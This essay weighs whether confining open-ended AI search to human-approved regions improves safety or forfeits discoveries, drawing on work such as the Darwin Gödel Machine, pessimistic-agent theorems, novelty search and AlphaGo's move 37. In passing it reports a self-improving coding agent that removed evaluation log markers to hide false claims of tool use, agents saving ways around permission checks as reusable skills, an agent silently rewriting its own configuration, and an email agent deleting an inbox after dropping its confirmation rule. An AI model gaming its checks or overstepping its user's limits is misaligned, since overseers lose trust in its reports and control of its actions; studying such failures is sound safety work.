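# Whether keeping AI exploration within human-approved regions is a safety benefit or a discovery cost

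## What it means to keep exploration within a human-approved region

Open-ended search keeps producing new artifacts, such as designs, programs or behaviours, and builds on them, with no fixed final goal. The standard example is biological evolution, which produced photosynthesis, flight and human intelligence without a target. Researchers in artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in software, have tried for decades to write open-ended programs. Large language models have made this more practical because they can vary an existing artifact and estimate which variants people would find interesting.

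People can influence an open-ended search by approving or rejecting what it produces. The approved region is the set of artifacts or actions that human judges, or a model trained on their judgements, would accept. A search is steered when human approval influences what it keeps and explores next, and unsteered otherwise. Some argue that steering makes open-ended systems more predictable and therefore safer. Critics reply that it causes narrowing, a loss of range in what the search visits, and so misses valuable discoveries and gives an advantage to developers who leave their search unrestricted. Other researchers reject this opposition and think good guidance can serve both safety and discovery.

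### A loop with an archive

Many open-ended programs repeatedly take an artifact from an archive, make a variant of it, judge the variant, and store it if it passes, so that later rounds can build on it. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applied this loop to a coding agent, a language model with tools for reading and changing software. The archive begins with one agent. In each round, the program picks a parent from the archive, and the parent examines the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature for itself, and writes that feature into its own code. The child then takes a coding test and enters the archive if it runs and can still edit a codebase. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, up from 20% for the original agent.

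The archive matters because an agent that scores lower than its parent can still lead to a better one. This happened twice in the final agent's ancestry, at rounds 4 and 56, and each time a later descendant was better than all its predecessors. A rule that kept only improvements would have discarded these stepping stones, which are intermediate results that lead to a valuable one whether or not they look valuable themselves.

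The Darwin Gödel Machine uses a test to judge its candidates, and human taste doesn't affect which one becomes the next parent. *Open-endedness* (Stanley, Lehman and Soros, 2017) describes Picbreeder, a website that runs much the same loop with human approval in place of the test. Visitors breed images by choosing the ones they want to develop further, and their choices have built an archive that has branched out into insects, animals and faces.

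### The formal definition

A process can produce new output forever without being open-ended in any useful sense. Static on a television screen never repeats, and nobody would call it inventive. To rule out such cases, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, defined open-endedness relative to an observer: a system is open-ended if the sequence of artifacts it produces is both novel and learnable to that observer. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, adopt the definition and write it as two inequalities. Suppose an observer has seen everything up to time $s$ and tries to predict the artifact that will appear at a later time $u$. A loss measures how badly the prediction misses. For short, let $e(s,u)$ be that loss, averaged over chance. Novelty is the condition

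$$\text{for all } s<u \text{ there is a } v>u \text{ with}\quad e(s,v) > e(s,u)$$

In words: freeze the observer's knowledge at any moment, pick any later artifact, and a still later one will be harder to predict. Learnability is the condition

$$\text{for all } r<s<u:\quad e(s,u) < e(r,u)$$

An observer who has seen more of the history predicts any given future artifact better than one who has seen less.

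Television static fails the novelty condition. Once the observer has learned that every pattern is equally likely, nothing that follows is harder to predict than what came before. If someone keeps switching the set to unrelated random channels, the observer keeps being surprised, but watching the old channels doesn't help predict the next one, so learnability fails. Hughes and colleagues say that AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, meets both conditions. During training it kept finding strategies that beat even people who had studied its earlier ones, and people who studied its play improved against it.

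Whether a system keeps producing surprises depends on who is watching and for how long. Hughes and colleagues give the example of AdA, an agent that learns tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world. Its new abilities surprise a human observer for about a month of training, then begin to level off.

Neither inequality has a term for value or harm, so a sequence of increasingly ingenious poisons could satisfy both. The definition is relevant to the approved region if judges accept only artifacts that today's observer can predict to within some fixed loss. Artifacts can then become harder to predict only up to that limit, by increments that shrink toward zero. A rule that excludes harmful artifacts does not automatically limit unpredictability in this way, because an artifact can be surprising without being harmful.

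### Where approval enters the loop

Human approval can act as a filter that rejects artifacts outright. Some open-ended searches already use filters. One of the conditions that Soros and Stanley proposed in 2014 for open-ended evolution is a minimal criterion that every individual must meet before it can reproduce, and the Darwin Gödel Machine requires that a child still be able to edit code. A filter based on human approval is stricter. Sheth and colleagues recommend it as one form of oversight, with people deciding which artifacts pass to the next round. Artifacts outside the approved region leave no descendants, but they have still been created, and often somebody had to run them to judge them.

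A filter also protects only the stage where it is applied. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models repeatedly rewrite small programs that enforce access permissions, mostly to make them more efficient. After four generations the experimenters changed the permission rules, which made some of the optimised programs unsafe. When they re-tested only the programs used as starting points for the next edit, 132 of 432 deployed program states were unsafe, exactly as many as with no re-testing. When they re-tested the deployed programs instead, the number fell to zero on the same test suite, although 46 of the starting points were still unsafe. Separately composed tests found unsafe behaviour in 2 of the 72 final programs, so the re-testing missed cases its suite did not cover. The tasks were narrow and artificial, but the result shows a difference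 between approving what a search builds on and approving what people then use, which the word "approval" tends to obscure.

A selection bias is milder. Everything stays in the archive, and approval only changes the odds that the search will build on it. The Darwin Gödel Machine has this kind of bias, though test scores set it rather than people. Agents with high scores and few children are the most likely to be chosen as parents, but every agent in the archive has some chance. *ParamExplorer* (2025), a framework for exploring the settings of generative art programs, has a version that uses a person's feedback. Each time the user responds well to a picture, the program can create a new population of settings around it. A separate population samples the whole space, except for spots already known to be unproductive. The program picks among the populations with equal odds at each step, so on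 average half the steps sample the whole space when there is one approved population, and one in ten do when there are nine. A selection bias therefore still allows the search to leave the approved region, but it may do so less often as approvals accumulate, unless the designer reserves a minimum share of steps for exploring outside it.

The remaining option is to penalise the system for departing from a reference policy, a trusted model of behaviour. In its simplest form, the system's score is its reward minus a coefficient times its distance from the reference. Suppose a familiar action has a reward of 5 at distance 0, and a strange one has a reward of 10 at distance 3. With a coefficient of 2, the strange action scores 4, which is below the familiar action's 5, but with a coefficient of 1 it scores 7 and becomes the better choice. A large enough reward can therefore outweigh the penalty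 for any action outside the region. The penalty also depends only on distance, so it is the same for a harmless action and a dangerous one equally far from the reference. Sheth and colleagues suggest a variant that forbids exploration beyond a set distance from behaviour already known to be safe, which in practice is a filter again.

### What "approved" can mean

Judges can accept an artifact because they like it, because they understand it, or because they think it harmless, and an artifact can meet one of these criteria without meeting the others. AlphaGo won Go games with moves that professionals would rarely have chosen. The moves were harmless, but a preference model, which uses a record of people's choices to predict which of two outputs they would prefer, would have ranked them low if it had been trained on professional games. Players came to understand some of the moves, but only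 by studying the games afterwards.

No move in Go is dangerous, but the permission experiments include a case where an agent's action can be. Zhang, Wang and colleagues describe an agent that checks its permission before every protected action. A more efficient version stores the answer and checks again only when the version number of its access token changes. It passes every test, any engineer can follow it, and its owner has good reason to like it. Later, the service introduces delegated permissions, which someone higher in the chain can revoke without changing that number. After such a revocation, the agent keeps acting on a permission it no longer has.

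The cached program shows that a judgement of harmlessness applies only to the time when it is made. Sheth and colleagues define an artifact as acceptably safe at time $t$ if its expected harm, given what the observer knows at $t$, stays below a threshold. Understanding differs from harmlessness because learnability already requires a form of it. Hughes and colleagues point out that once artifacts become too complex for people to learn from, the system is no longer open-ended for human observers. They treat the ability to guide a system as a separate problem, since people may understand an artifact and still be unable to direct the search that produced it.

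People cannot inspect everything a fast search produces, so a model or a test often stands in for them, and the approved region is in practice whatever the stand-in accepts. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) describes how one descendant in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments got a perfect score by removing the log markers that the evaluation used to detect false claims of tool use. This is reward hacking, scoring well on the measured reward in a way the designer did not want, and it is hard to imagine anyone who read the change approving it on any of the three grounds. Systems that ask a language model what people would find interesting have a further limit, because they measure something close to liking and do not ask about harm.

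### The dispute in its first form

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) described *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* as, to their knowledge, the first paper to examine how open-ended search bears on AI safety, though earlier work had touched on the subject. The paper appeared in the proceedings of the 2020 Conference on Artificial Life. Their main worry was that designers can steer an open-ended search only indirectly. An engineer who trains a classifier can reward accuracy, which is more or less what she wants, but the designer of an open-ended search sets incentives and an environment and hopes that something good comes out. They compare this to regulating an economy.

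Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate the tension between control and creativity by comparing two societies trying to develop the same technology. In one, scientists follow any interest and share all their findings. In the other, a central agency controls what scientists work on and what they may tell each other. The controlled society seems likely to make poor progress, while the free one may well publish the means of making biological or nuclear weapons along the way. Ecoffet and colleagues do not say which is better, and the comparison could not settle it, because it considers only extremes and varies both the choice of research and the sharing of results. Approval in a search loop corresponds to control over what scientists work on. Secrecy about results is a separate measure with its own drawbacks.

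Their evidence from nature was mixed. Breeders produced tame foxes in about 30 generations, which suggests that selection by people can shape what an open-ended process has already made. But interventions in whole ecologies have often gone wrong. An attempt to raise honey production produced "killer bees", and the cane toads released in Australia did great damage without solving the problem they were meant for. Breeding foxes is probably closer to having a human judge a small archive, and releasing toads to releasing a system into the world, but nobody had tested that analogy in software. The three said that existing experiments allowed no firm conclusion about whether the tension can be resolved, and they offered few confident recommendations. One project they proposed, selective discovery, would study whether a search can reach the desirable parts of a space without ever evaluating a catastrophic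 artifact, such as a robot controller that wrecks the robot, and how much avoiding such artifacts hinders the search. They also suggested that models of human preferences might guide open-ended evolution, since asking people about every artifact would be too expensive.

Rohin Shah, who summarised Ecoffet and colleagues' paper in *Alignment Newsletter #115*, doubted that it had found a new type of problem. He expected the work needed to resemble safety work for deep reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from reward, and to differ only in difficulty. Later authors have mostly sided with Ecoffet and colleagues. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) holds that the same mechanism would make a system both open-ended and hard to constrain. Sheth and colleagues go further and assert that safety, speed and novelty cannot all be maximised at once. Their example is OpenClaw, a fast-growing ecosystem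 of AI agents. A security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in its registry of add-on skills. The example shows growth outpacing security, but it does not measure how much novelty would have to be given up for a given amount of safety.

Whether steering a search with human judgement is a benefit or a cost depends on what it is compared with and on which harms and discoveries are counted. Steered search could be compared with the same search run with no human judgement and full access to the outside world. It could also be compared with unsteered search in a sandbox, an isolated environment in which a system's actions are meant to have no outside effect. Zhang, Hu and colleagues worked in roughly this way, with time limits and people watching the code changes. A third alternative is to replace human opinion with a verifier, such as a proof checker, which accepts a correct proof whether or not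 anyone likes or expects it. Steering may look valuable against the first alternative and add little to the other two. The comparison should also separate damage done while a search is running from damage done by a product that somebody later deploys. The choice of judge affects which discoveries are counted, because people who count only the results they recognise will miss whatever their own approval kept out.

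## The case that the restriction makes open-ended systems safer

Developers normally test a system before they release it and rely on the result afterwards. This is reasonable when the system stays the same, but an open-ended search keeps changing what it produces. Sheth and colleagues argue that such systems are unpredictable by definition. If a larger prediction loss means a lower probability, as they assume, the novelty condition implies that there is always a later artifact that an observer with fixed knowledge considers less likely. An engineer who trains an agent on a fixed reward can at least expect high-reward behaviour to become more common, but she has no similar way to predict the results of a search that rewards novelty.

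### A safety check covers only what it examined

Sheth and colleagues express the problem as a failure of certification. Let $R_s(A_u)$ be the harm that an observer at time $s$ expects from the artifact $A_u$, which will appear at a later time $u$. With $\epsilon$ as the threshold for acceptable safety, certification fails if

$$\text{there are } s<u<v \text{ with}\quad R_s(A_u)\le\epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad R_s(A_v)>\epsilon$$

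The inequality holds when the artifact at time $u$ looks safe enough and a later one does not. It defines a failure but does not prove that one will occur. The novelty condition does not imply the inequality, since a search could produce ever stranger wallpaper patterns and never come near the threshold. The inequality also misses the most worrying case, in which the estimate is low and the artifact does harm anyway. Both estimates use what the observer knows at time $s$, so when the inequality holds, the observer already expects the later artifact to be dangerous.

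The argument is more convincing as a claim about evidence. Developers can use tests of current artifacts to judge later ones only to the extent that the two are similar, and an open-ended search makes them less similar over time. The old tests then give little reason for confidence in the new artifacts, even if nothing suggests that the new ones are worse. Developers can keep retesting, or they can restrict the search to a region where their earlier tests still apply.

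Some experiments show safety fading in this way. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) compared language models before and after they trained on data they had generated themselves. Every model became less safe, and the losses accumulated over successive rounds. SEAgent, an agent that trains on tasks it sets itself, also became less safe in most risk categories of a test for computer-using agents. These results show that a system can lose a property it had when somebody checked it if it keeps changing, but they don't isolate novelty as the cause, because the systems were training themselves to do tasks better. Sheth and colleagues cite a report of the same thing outside the laboratory, in which an OpenClaw agent scheduled a nightly job that added instructions to its own configuration file. Its behaviour changed as a result, and nobody noticed for two weeks.

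Approval inside the search loop has a further advantage over approval at the end, because later artifacts inherit from earlier ones. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, describe two coding agents that find the same way around a permission check. One uses it once without saving it, while the other saves it as a reusable skill, earns a high score with it, and uses it in later work. A model trained on that work may learn the same shortcut. A security check at the point of selection would stop the shortcut from spreading, whereas a reviewer who sees only the final products would have to find it in every descendant. Gong and colleagues caution that the best-known studies of sandbox escape and sabotage do not necessarily show risks building up through self-improvement. Checking ancestors also may not be enough, since in the access-permission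 experiments described earlier, such checks missed unsafe programs that were in use.

### Exploring near behaviour already known to be safe

The proposal that best fits this argument is to let a search explore only a small neighbourhood around behaviour already known to be safe. Sheth and colleagues suggest that in simple domains, engineers could specify the limits formally, and in domains that involve language, a language model could estimate how new and risky each candidate is. They would also consider a complexity or novelty budget that caps how much one artifact may differ from the last, so that reviewers can keep up.

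A neighbourhood is safe only if harm changes gradually with distance. Suppose a known artifact $a$ has harm $h(a)$, and harm never rises by more than $L$ per unit of distance. Then an artifact $b$ at distance $d$ satisfies

$$h(b)\le h(a)+L\,d$$

If $h(a)$ is 0.1, $L$ is 0.5 and the limit is 0.4, the search can safely go as far as 0.6 from $a$. Reviewers can then examine an artifact near the edge and, if it proves harmless enough, make it the centre of a new neighbourhood. The region can therefore grow as people learn.

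Software often breaks the condition. The agent that stored its permissions to save time differed from the safe version by one optimisation, so their code is similar, but their consequences may be very different. The method's safety therefore depends heavily on how distance is measured, and a measure based on consequences is much harder to compute than one based on text.

### The danger of trying everything

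Later learning cannot correct some mistakes. Much of the theory of reinforcement learning avoids this problem by assuming that an agent can get from any state to any other, and so recover from every mistake. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) dropped this assumption and examined what happens to an agent that explores enough to become optimal everywhere.

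Their agent receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Write $V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t})$ for the discounted future reward that policy $\pi$ can expect in environment $\nu$ after the history $h_{<t}$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $V^*_\nu(h_{<t})$ for the best that any policy could expect from there. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate,

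$$V^*_\nu(h_{<t})-V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t})\to 0 \quad\text{with probability 1}$$

The standard is lenient in one respect. It compares the agent with the best possible behaviour from its current position, so an agent in a trap with no way out counts as optimal.

The theorem's one assumption about the real environment, which Cohen and colleagues call "No Heaven", is that no course of action leads to near-maximal reward forever. Under this assumption, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. An event is inaccessible when the agent no longer gets recurring, recognisable opportunities to cause it with at least some fixed probability. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent either destroys itself or loses the ability to do so. Cohen and colleagues describe that loss as incapacitation, because a real-world agent that cannot reach any state that would destroy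 it must have lost many ordinary powers.

The proof supposes that an agent tries some course of action only finitely many times. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen so far, but one more attempt there would bring maximal reward forever. The agent cannot rule out this environment, and would fall short in it by never making the attempt. To be optimal in all computable environments, an agent must therefore try every computable course of action infinitely often in every recognisable situation that keeps recurring. If one of these courses of action has at least a probability $p$ of destroying the agent each time, the agent's chance of surviving $n$ separate attempts is at most $(1-p)^n$. With $p=0.01$, this bound is about 37% after 100 attempts and less than 1% after 500. A slightly weaker version of the result holds for agents that become optimal only on average over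 time.

This proof does not involve human approval, and an agent can avoid the result without it. AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises expected reward given its beliefs, may stop exploring once the risk looks too high. It is therefore not asymptotically optimal, but Cohen and colleagues think its caution is reasonable. The theorem also does not apply directly to a program that evolves images or code, because a search for novelty does not have to try everything, and a bad artifact usually does not destroy the archive. The theorem does support the narrower claim that if a system acts on the world and some of its actions are irreversible, its designers should not want it to try everything.

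The same paper offers an alternative called Mentee, an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor. It hands over control more often when it expects to learn a lot from watching. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it hands over falls to zero. In a test on a ten-by-ten grid, some squares were traps that gave a reward of −30 for ever. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee scored higher than its mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, and it handed over on about 7% of steps. Its guarantee covers only exploration, so Mentee can still walk into a trap while pursuing reward if it generalises badly from what it has seen.

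### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that is cautious in pursuing reward as well. It weights possible models of the world by the evidence for them. At each step it selects the most probable models until their combined weight exceeds $\beta$, such as 0.95. It values each policy by the selected model in which it does worst, then follows the policy with the highest value. It calls on the mentor when the mentor seems likely to do much better, or when every policy has a worst-case value of zero.

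Suppose some event $E$ has never happened. Let $\mu$ be the true world, and let $\mu_E$ be an imaginary copy that behaves identically until $E$ occurs and then gives zero reward for ever. All the evidence so far fits both equally well, so the agent cannot rule out the copy. If $\beta$ is high enough, $\mu_E$ stays among the models that the agent considers, and any action that would cause $E$ has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then chooses something else or lets the mentor decide. Nobody has to tell it what $E$ is, or even that $E$ would be bad. If $w(\mu_E)$ is the weight of the copy at the start, then

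$$P(\text{the agent is never the first to cause } E)\;\ge\;1-\frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)}$$

The required caution can be extreme. If the copy starts with a weight of one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires a $\beta$ of 0.99999999. For any fixed $\beta$, the bound guarantees nothing when the copy's weight is at most $1-\beta$. A prior that favours simple models therefore protects better against disasters that can be described briefly than against those that need a long description.

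Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor while asking for help less and less. As $\beta$ approaches 1, the probability that it ever takes an action the mentor would never take goes to zero. This is close to a formal version of staying inside an approved region, yet the agent can still outperform the mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose heads or tails, although heads earns twice the reward. The pessimistic agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time.

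The guarantee applies to any unprecedented event, whether a disaster or a cure. It holds only if the true world is among the models the agent considers, and the calculation is intractable unless those models are very simple. Cohen and Hutter hope that practical approximations will keep some of the protection, but they have not proved that they will.

The mentor may also cause $E$, so the result is useful only if people can trust the mentor not to. This is different from trusting someone to judge a machine's proposals. Cohen and colleagues point out that a person may never carry out a dangerous sequence of actions because it is too complex and unfamiliar, yet fail to recognise it as dangerous. A mentor only has to avoid such sequences, whereas a judge has to notice them. The theorem therefore better supports limiting a system to what trusted people would do than limiting it to what they would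 accept.

### Discoveries that are harmful in themselves

A discovery can be dangerous even if the search that produced it harmed nobody. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this argument in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, for beneficial technologies, or grey, for mixed ones. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear weapon from common materials. Nuclear weapons turned out to be hard to make, but nobody could be sure of that before doing the research, and a society cannot undo a discovery. He proposes that if technology keeps developing, it will eventually reach such a capability, and that devastation will then be very likely unless societies become much better at preventing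 its use.

If Bostrom is right, a fast open-ended search draws more balls from the urn, and from parts of it that people know less well. An approved region may reduce the number of unfamiliar draws, but it doesn't protect against a black ball close to familiar technology. Bostrom thought a general halt to invention was impractical, and favoured slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. That requires judging where a search is going rather than preferring what people already recognise.

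Filtering does little against harmful knowledge, because the reviewer who rejects a dangerous recipe has already seen it. Ecoffet and colleagues proposed a selective discovery benchmark to measure whether a search can avoid finding such things in the first place. It would use MAP-Elites, an algorithm that sorts artifacts into niches and keeps the best one found in each. Given lists of wanted and unwanted niches, the search would have to fill the wanted ones with high-scoring artifacts without ever finding a high-scoring artifact for an unwanted one. Its designer could influence the search by choosing which niches it breeds new artifacts from. In a simpler version, a search would have to find as many new robot behaviours as possible without ever testing one that crashes into a wall.

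Ecoffet and colleagues thought that relationships in meaning between niches might help to steer such a search, but they did not run the experiment. The task could be hard where wanted and unwanted niches are close together. For instance, a search for pesticides would have to avoid nerve agents, which are chemically related to some pesticides. The benchmark also requires someone to name the unwanted niches in advance, so it would measure how well a search can avoid known dangers, while the pessimistic agent is meant to deal with dangers nobody has thought of.

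### The limits of isolation

A developer who wants to avoid steering the search can run it in a sandbox and have people inspect the results before anyone uses them. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this with a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine that can also rewrite its own self-improvement procedure. They ran its code in containers with no general access to outside networks, limited its time and computing power, and logged every change. In their main experiments, the program could not alter the tests or the rule for choosing which earlier versions to build on. They warn that self-improving systems may come to evolve much faster than people can audit them, and that such safeguards may become strained or infeasible.

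A sandbox also gives no protection once people let an agent work on real accounts. Sheth and colleagues describe another OpenClaw agent, which was handling email for a user who had told it to ask for confirmation before acting. When its working memory filled up, the step that condenses older material discarded that instruction, and the agent continued its task without it and began deleting the inbox. Nobody had attacked the agent, and the user could not stop it remotely.

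The deleted emails show how an agent can break a limit that its user thought was in force. The agent was working on a real inbox and pursuing a set task, so the incident does not show a sandbox failing or provide evidence that novelty-seeking systems are more dangerous than others. Approval of finished artifacts may not have helped, since the damage happened while the agent was working. A limit on its actions that did not depend on its memory would have been more relevant.

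Sheth and colleagues argue that coordination among agents is no evidence of safety, and that agents acting together can also make a failure worse. They are replying to researchers who hope that steering will prove unnecessary because interacting agents will come to cooperate and so regulate themselves.

### Objections and replies

An approved region can contain predictable harms. A program that reliably deletes its user's files is easy to predict, and judges can accept an artifact that only looks good. Defenders of the restriction can answer that predictable harms are easier to manage, because people can prepare for a danger they have met before and notice sooner when a system departs from its usual behaviour. This is a real benefit, but it depends on judges who check for harm rather than accept what is familiar.

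Critics can also object that the theorems cover a huge range of imaginary worlds, including some where the hundredth leap from a cliff brings eternal reward. Cohen and colleagues defend this generality because they want to understand advanced agents in the real world, which is neither fully observable nor made up of a small number of states. A result limited to simpler settings might stop mattering as AI improved. Their answer explains why the problem is hard to fix through engineering, but it doesn't estimate how soon a real system would run into it. That matters because the theorem concerns what happens eventually, while real searches stop after finitely many steps.

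The need for a trustworthy mentor is a more serious difficulty. Cohen and colleagues note that the mentor can be far from optimal as long as it is safe, and that an existing system with a good record could serve as one. They suggest a pilot for flying and a surgeon for surgery. Developers can apply a similar idea in training by rewarding an agent only for actions that an overseer approves. But open-ended search is valuable largely because it produces things nobody has seen, and no mentor has a record of acting safely in situations that are new to everyone.

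Defenders can reply that the restriction should vary with the stakes and loosen as knowledge grows. Sheth and colleagues would allow freer exploration in art and games, and more caution in science and robotics until oversight improves. They say they are concerned about unconstrained systems in settings where a failure could be severe or irreversible, and do not want to limit creativity in general. Cohen and colleagues compare safe exploration to bringing up a child. Parents try to arrange a child's surroundings so that a mistake may break an arm but not a neck, until the child can judge which unknown things are too dangerous to try.

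## The case that the restriction forgoes valuable discoveries

Critics of the restriction can accept that it prevents some harm. They object that a judge has to accept or reject a result when it appears, and the results that matter most for later progress may not look important at that point.

### Stepping stones that do not look promising

The computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley developed this argument in evolutionary computation, where programs breed solutions to a problem by selection. The usual method scores each candidate by how close it comes to the goal and breeds from the highest scorers. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) compares the difficulty with this method to a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull your fingers outward. To escape, you have to push them further in, which looks like the opposite of progress. In a biological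 example from Stanley and colleagues, a program that breeds creatures to walk as fast as possible would throw away a precursor to wings because it doesn't make them walk faster.

The difficulty grows with ambition. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* argues that the more ambitious an objective is, the less its score tells a search about which way to go. A long route also gives a judge more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a discovery lies at the end of a chain of 20 intermediate results, and a judge recognises the worth of each with probability 0.9. If the judgements are independent, the whole chain survives with probability

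$$0.9^{20}\approx 0.12$$

For a chain of 74 results, the figure is about 0.0004. This calculation exaggerates the loss, because real searches usually have more than one route to a discovery, and something like a rejected result may turn up again. But a small error rate still compounds when each result depends on the one before.

The history of AI research offers some support for this argument. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that for many years AI researchers could not tell how much deep neural networks would achieve. The field supported several rival schools at once, and one of them kept working on neural networks. If a single judge had decided which approaches to pursue and had shared the majority's doubts, that work might have ended.

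### A maze with misleading dead ends

Lehman and Stanley proposed an algorithm called novelty search, which drops the goal and breeds from whichever candidates behave most differently from earlier ones. It scores a candidate $x$ by its average distance from its $k$ nearest neighbours, $\mu_1$ to $\mu_k$, in the current population and an archive of past novelties:

$$\rho(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{dist}(x,\mu_i)$$

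A high value means that few earlier candidates have done anything similar.

They tested it on simulated robots that had to find their way through mazes. Some dead ends were close to the exit in a straight line, so a robot could finish near the exit without being on a route to it. One version of the program rewarded robots for finishing near the exit, another rewarded them for finishing where no robot had finished before, and a third chose parents at random. They ran each version 40 times on each maze, with up to 250,000 robots per run.

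In the easier maze, novelty search and the goal-directed version, which rewarded robots for approaching the exit, both succeeded every time, but the goal-directed version needed about three times as many robots. In the harder maze, novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs. The goal-directed version succeeded in 3, no better than random selection, which succeeded in 4. In a second test, novelty search bred two-legged robots that walked significantly further than those bred for walking.

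Lehman and Stanley then removed two of the maze's outer walls, and novelty search's success rate fell to 5 of 100 runs, compared with 2 of 100 for the goal-directed version. A robot could now finish somewhere new by wandering into empty space in a slightly different direction, without learning anything about the maze. This result complicates using the experiment to argue against restriction in general, because a boundary had made the search far more effective. However, that boundary was a set of walls and didn't depend on anyone's judgment of the robots.

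The experimenters had also decided what counted as different behaviour, which they measured by where a robot finished. When they used its distance from the exit instead, robots on opposite sides of the maze could count as the same, and novelty search succeeded in only 11 of 40 runs. A judge who reduces each artifact to a single approval score may lose information in a similar way, by treating two artifacts as equal when they could lead to very different results.

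No person judged the robots in these runs. The experiment therefore supports the critics only to the extent that human approval works like a measure of distance from a known goal, favouring whatever resembles what people already want.

### Breeding pictures toward a target

Visitors to the website Picbreeder breed images, each drawn by a small network of mathematical functions that can grow as the image evolves. In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) took six images that visitors had already bred and tried to breed them again with the same algorithm, replacing the visitors' choices with a score for resemblance to the target image. They ran the algorithm 20 times for each target, for up to 30,000 generations per run, with 150 images per generation instead of Picbreeder's 15.

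| Target image | Successful runs out of 20 | Average generations when successful | Generations in the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 14 | 3,774 | 1 |
| Crescent | 11 | 3,500 | 12 |
| Eye | 1 | 4,840 | 12 |
| Warp | 0 | – | 5 |
| Butterfly | 0 | – | 90 |
| Skull | 0 | – | 74 |

Even the successful copies of the simplest image averaged about 23 connections, while the original network had 5. Woolley and Stanley think this happened because the program rewarded small gains in resemblance and so assembled the picture piece by piece. To check that the score was workable, they had also given the program the right network for that image and let it adjust only the strengths of the connections. It succeeded in 19 of 20 runs.

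The appearance of the skull's ancestors explains the failures better than any fault in the score. They look like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, so a more accurate measure of resemblance to a skull would have given them even lower scores. The visitors who bred them chose each image for its own appeal and were not trying to make a skull.

The comparison is less fair than it looks, because the visitors could stop at any image they liked, while the program had to reproduce one chosen after visitors had bred it. Hitting one particular target is harder by any method. Woolley and Stanley agree that even a person would find it virtually impossible to breed the skull again. They see Picbreeder's real achievement as regularly producing interesting images, whichever those are. The experiment therefore supports the narrower claim that aiming at a fixed target is a poor way to get the kind of thing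 people come across without one.

A larger complication for the critics is that people steered the Picbreeder search. The crescent and the doughnut survived because people approved them. The study is therefore evidence against judging intermediate results by their resemblance to a goal, but it gives no reason to think that people who judge them by how interesting they are would do equally badly.

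Picbreeder's conditions were unusual, however. *Picbreeder*, by Secretan, Beato and colleagues, describes how users could share their images and continue evolving other people's. Their tastes conflicted, and one user could breed an image that another had ignored. A single preference model trained on everyone's choices could lose much of that variety, and so could a company policy that all reviewers had to apply identically. The stepping-stone argument is therefore more convincing against uniform approval than against human taste in general.

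### Move 37

A move in a public Go match went against expert opinion and turned out well. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, played Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo played a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone to press it toward the edge. It played the move on the fifth line from the edge, although players learn to make it on the third or fourth.

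*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes two first-hand accounts of the game. David Silver, who was with DeepMind's team in Seoul, said in a 2020 interview that some players thought the operator had made a mistake. Marc Lanctot, who was watching from DeepMind's London office, recalls that the colleague narrating the match paused in surprise. The people in the room then spent an hour or two trying to work out what the program was planning. AlphaGo won the game.

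Google estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play AlphaGo's move 37. A filter that excluded every move with less than a 1 in 1,000 chance would have blocked it, and researchers who train agents only on approved actions concede that their method would have missed it too. The filter would also have blocked Lee Sedol's 78th move in the fourth game, one of the best human moves of the match, which had the same estimated odds according to a copy of Google's post on the website History of Information. Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016) reports that AlphaGo followed that move with a mistake and lost. Limiting an AI to what experts usually do can therefore exclude some of the best expert moves.

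Most moves that professionals never make are bad. Before AlphaGo found move 37, its developers had trained it to predict human experts' moves and then improved it through games against itself. According to Google Research's *AlphaGo*, a network that predicted the next move narrowed the search to the moves most likely to win. Human play gave the program a starting bias, but its later training and its search through possible continuations could override that bias. Move 37 is therefore good evidence against strictly excluding unfamiliar options, but weaker evidence against mildly favoring familiar ones.

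Silver says players have since come to consider move 37 reasonable, and Lanctot cites later research that found human play had improved as people learned from such programs. The approved region in Go now includes the move, but only because a program was free to play it first.

### Learning Go without human games

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* how DeepMind's next program, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play and learned without any human games. A neural network takes a board position and gives a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. The program uses these numbers to search through possible continuations before it chooses a move. This search usually finds better moves than the network alone, so training adjusts the network to match the search's choices and to predict the actual winner. The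 improved network then guides a better search in the next round of games.

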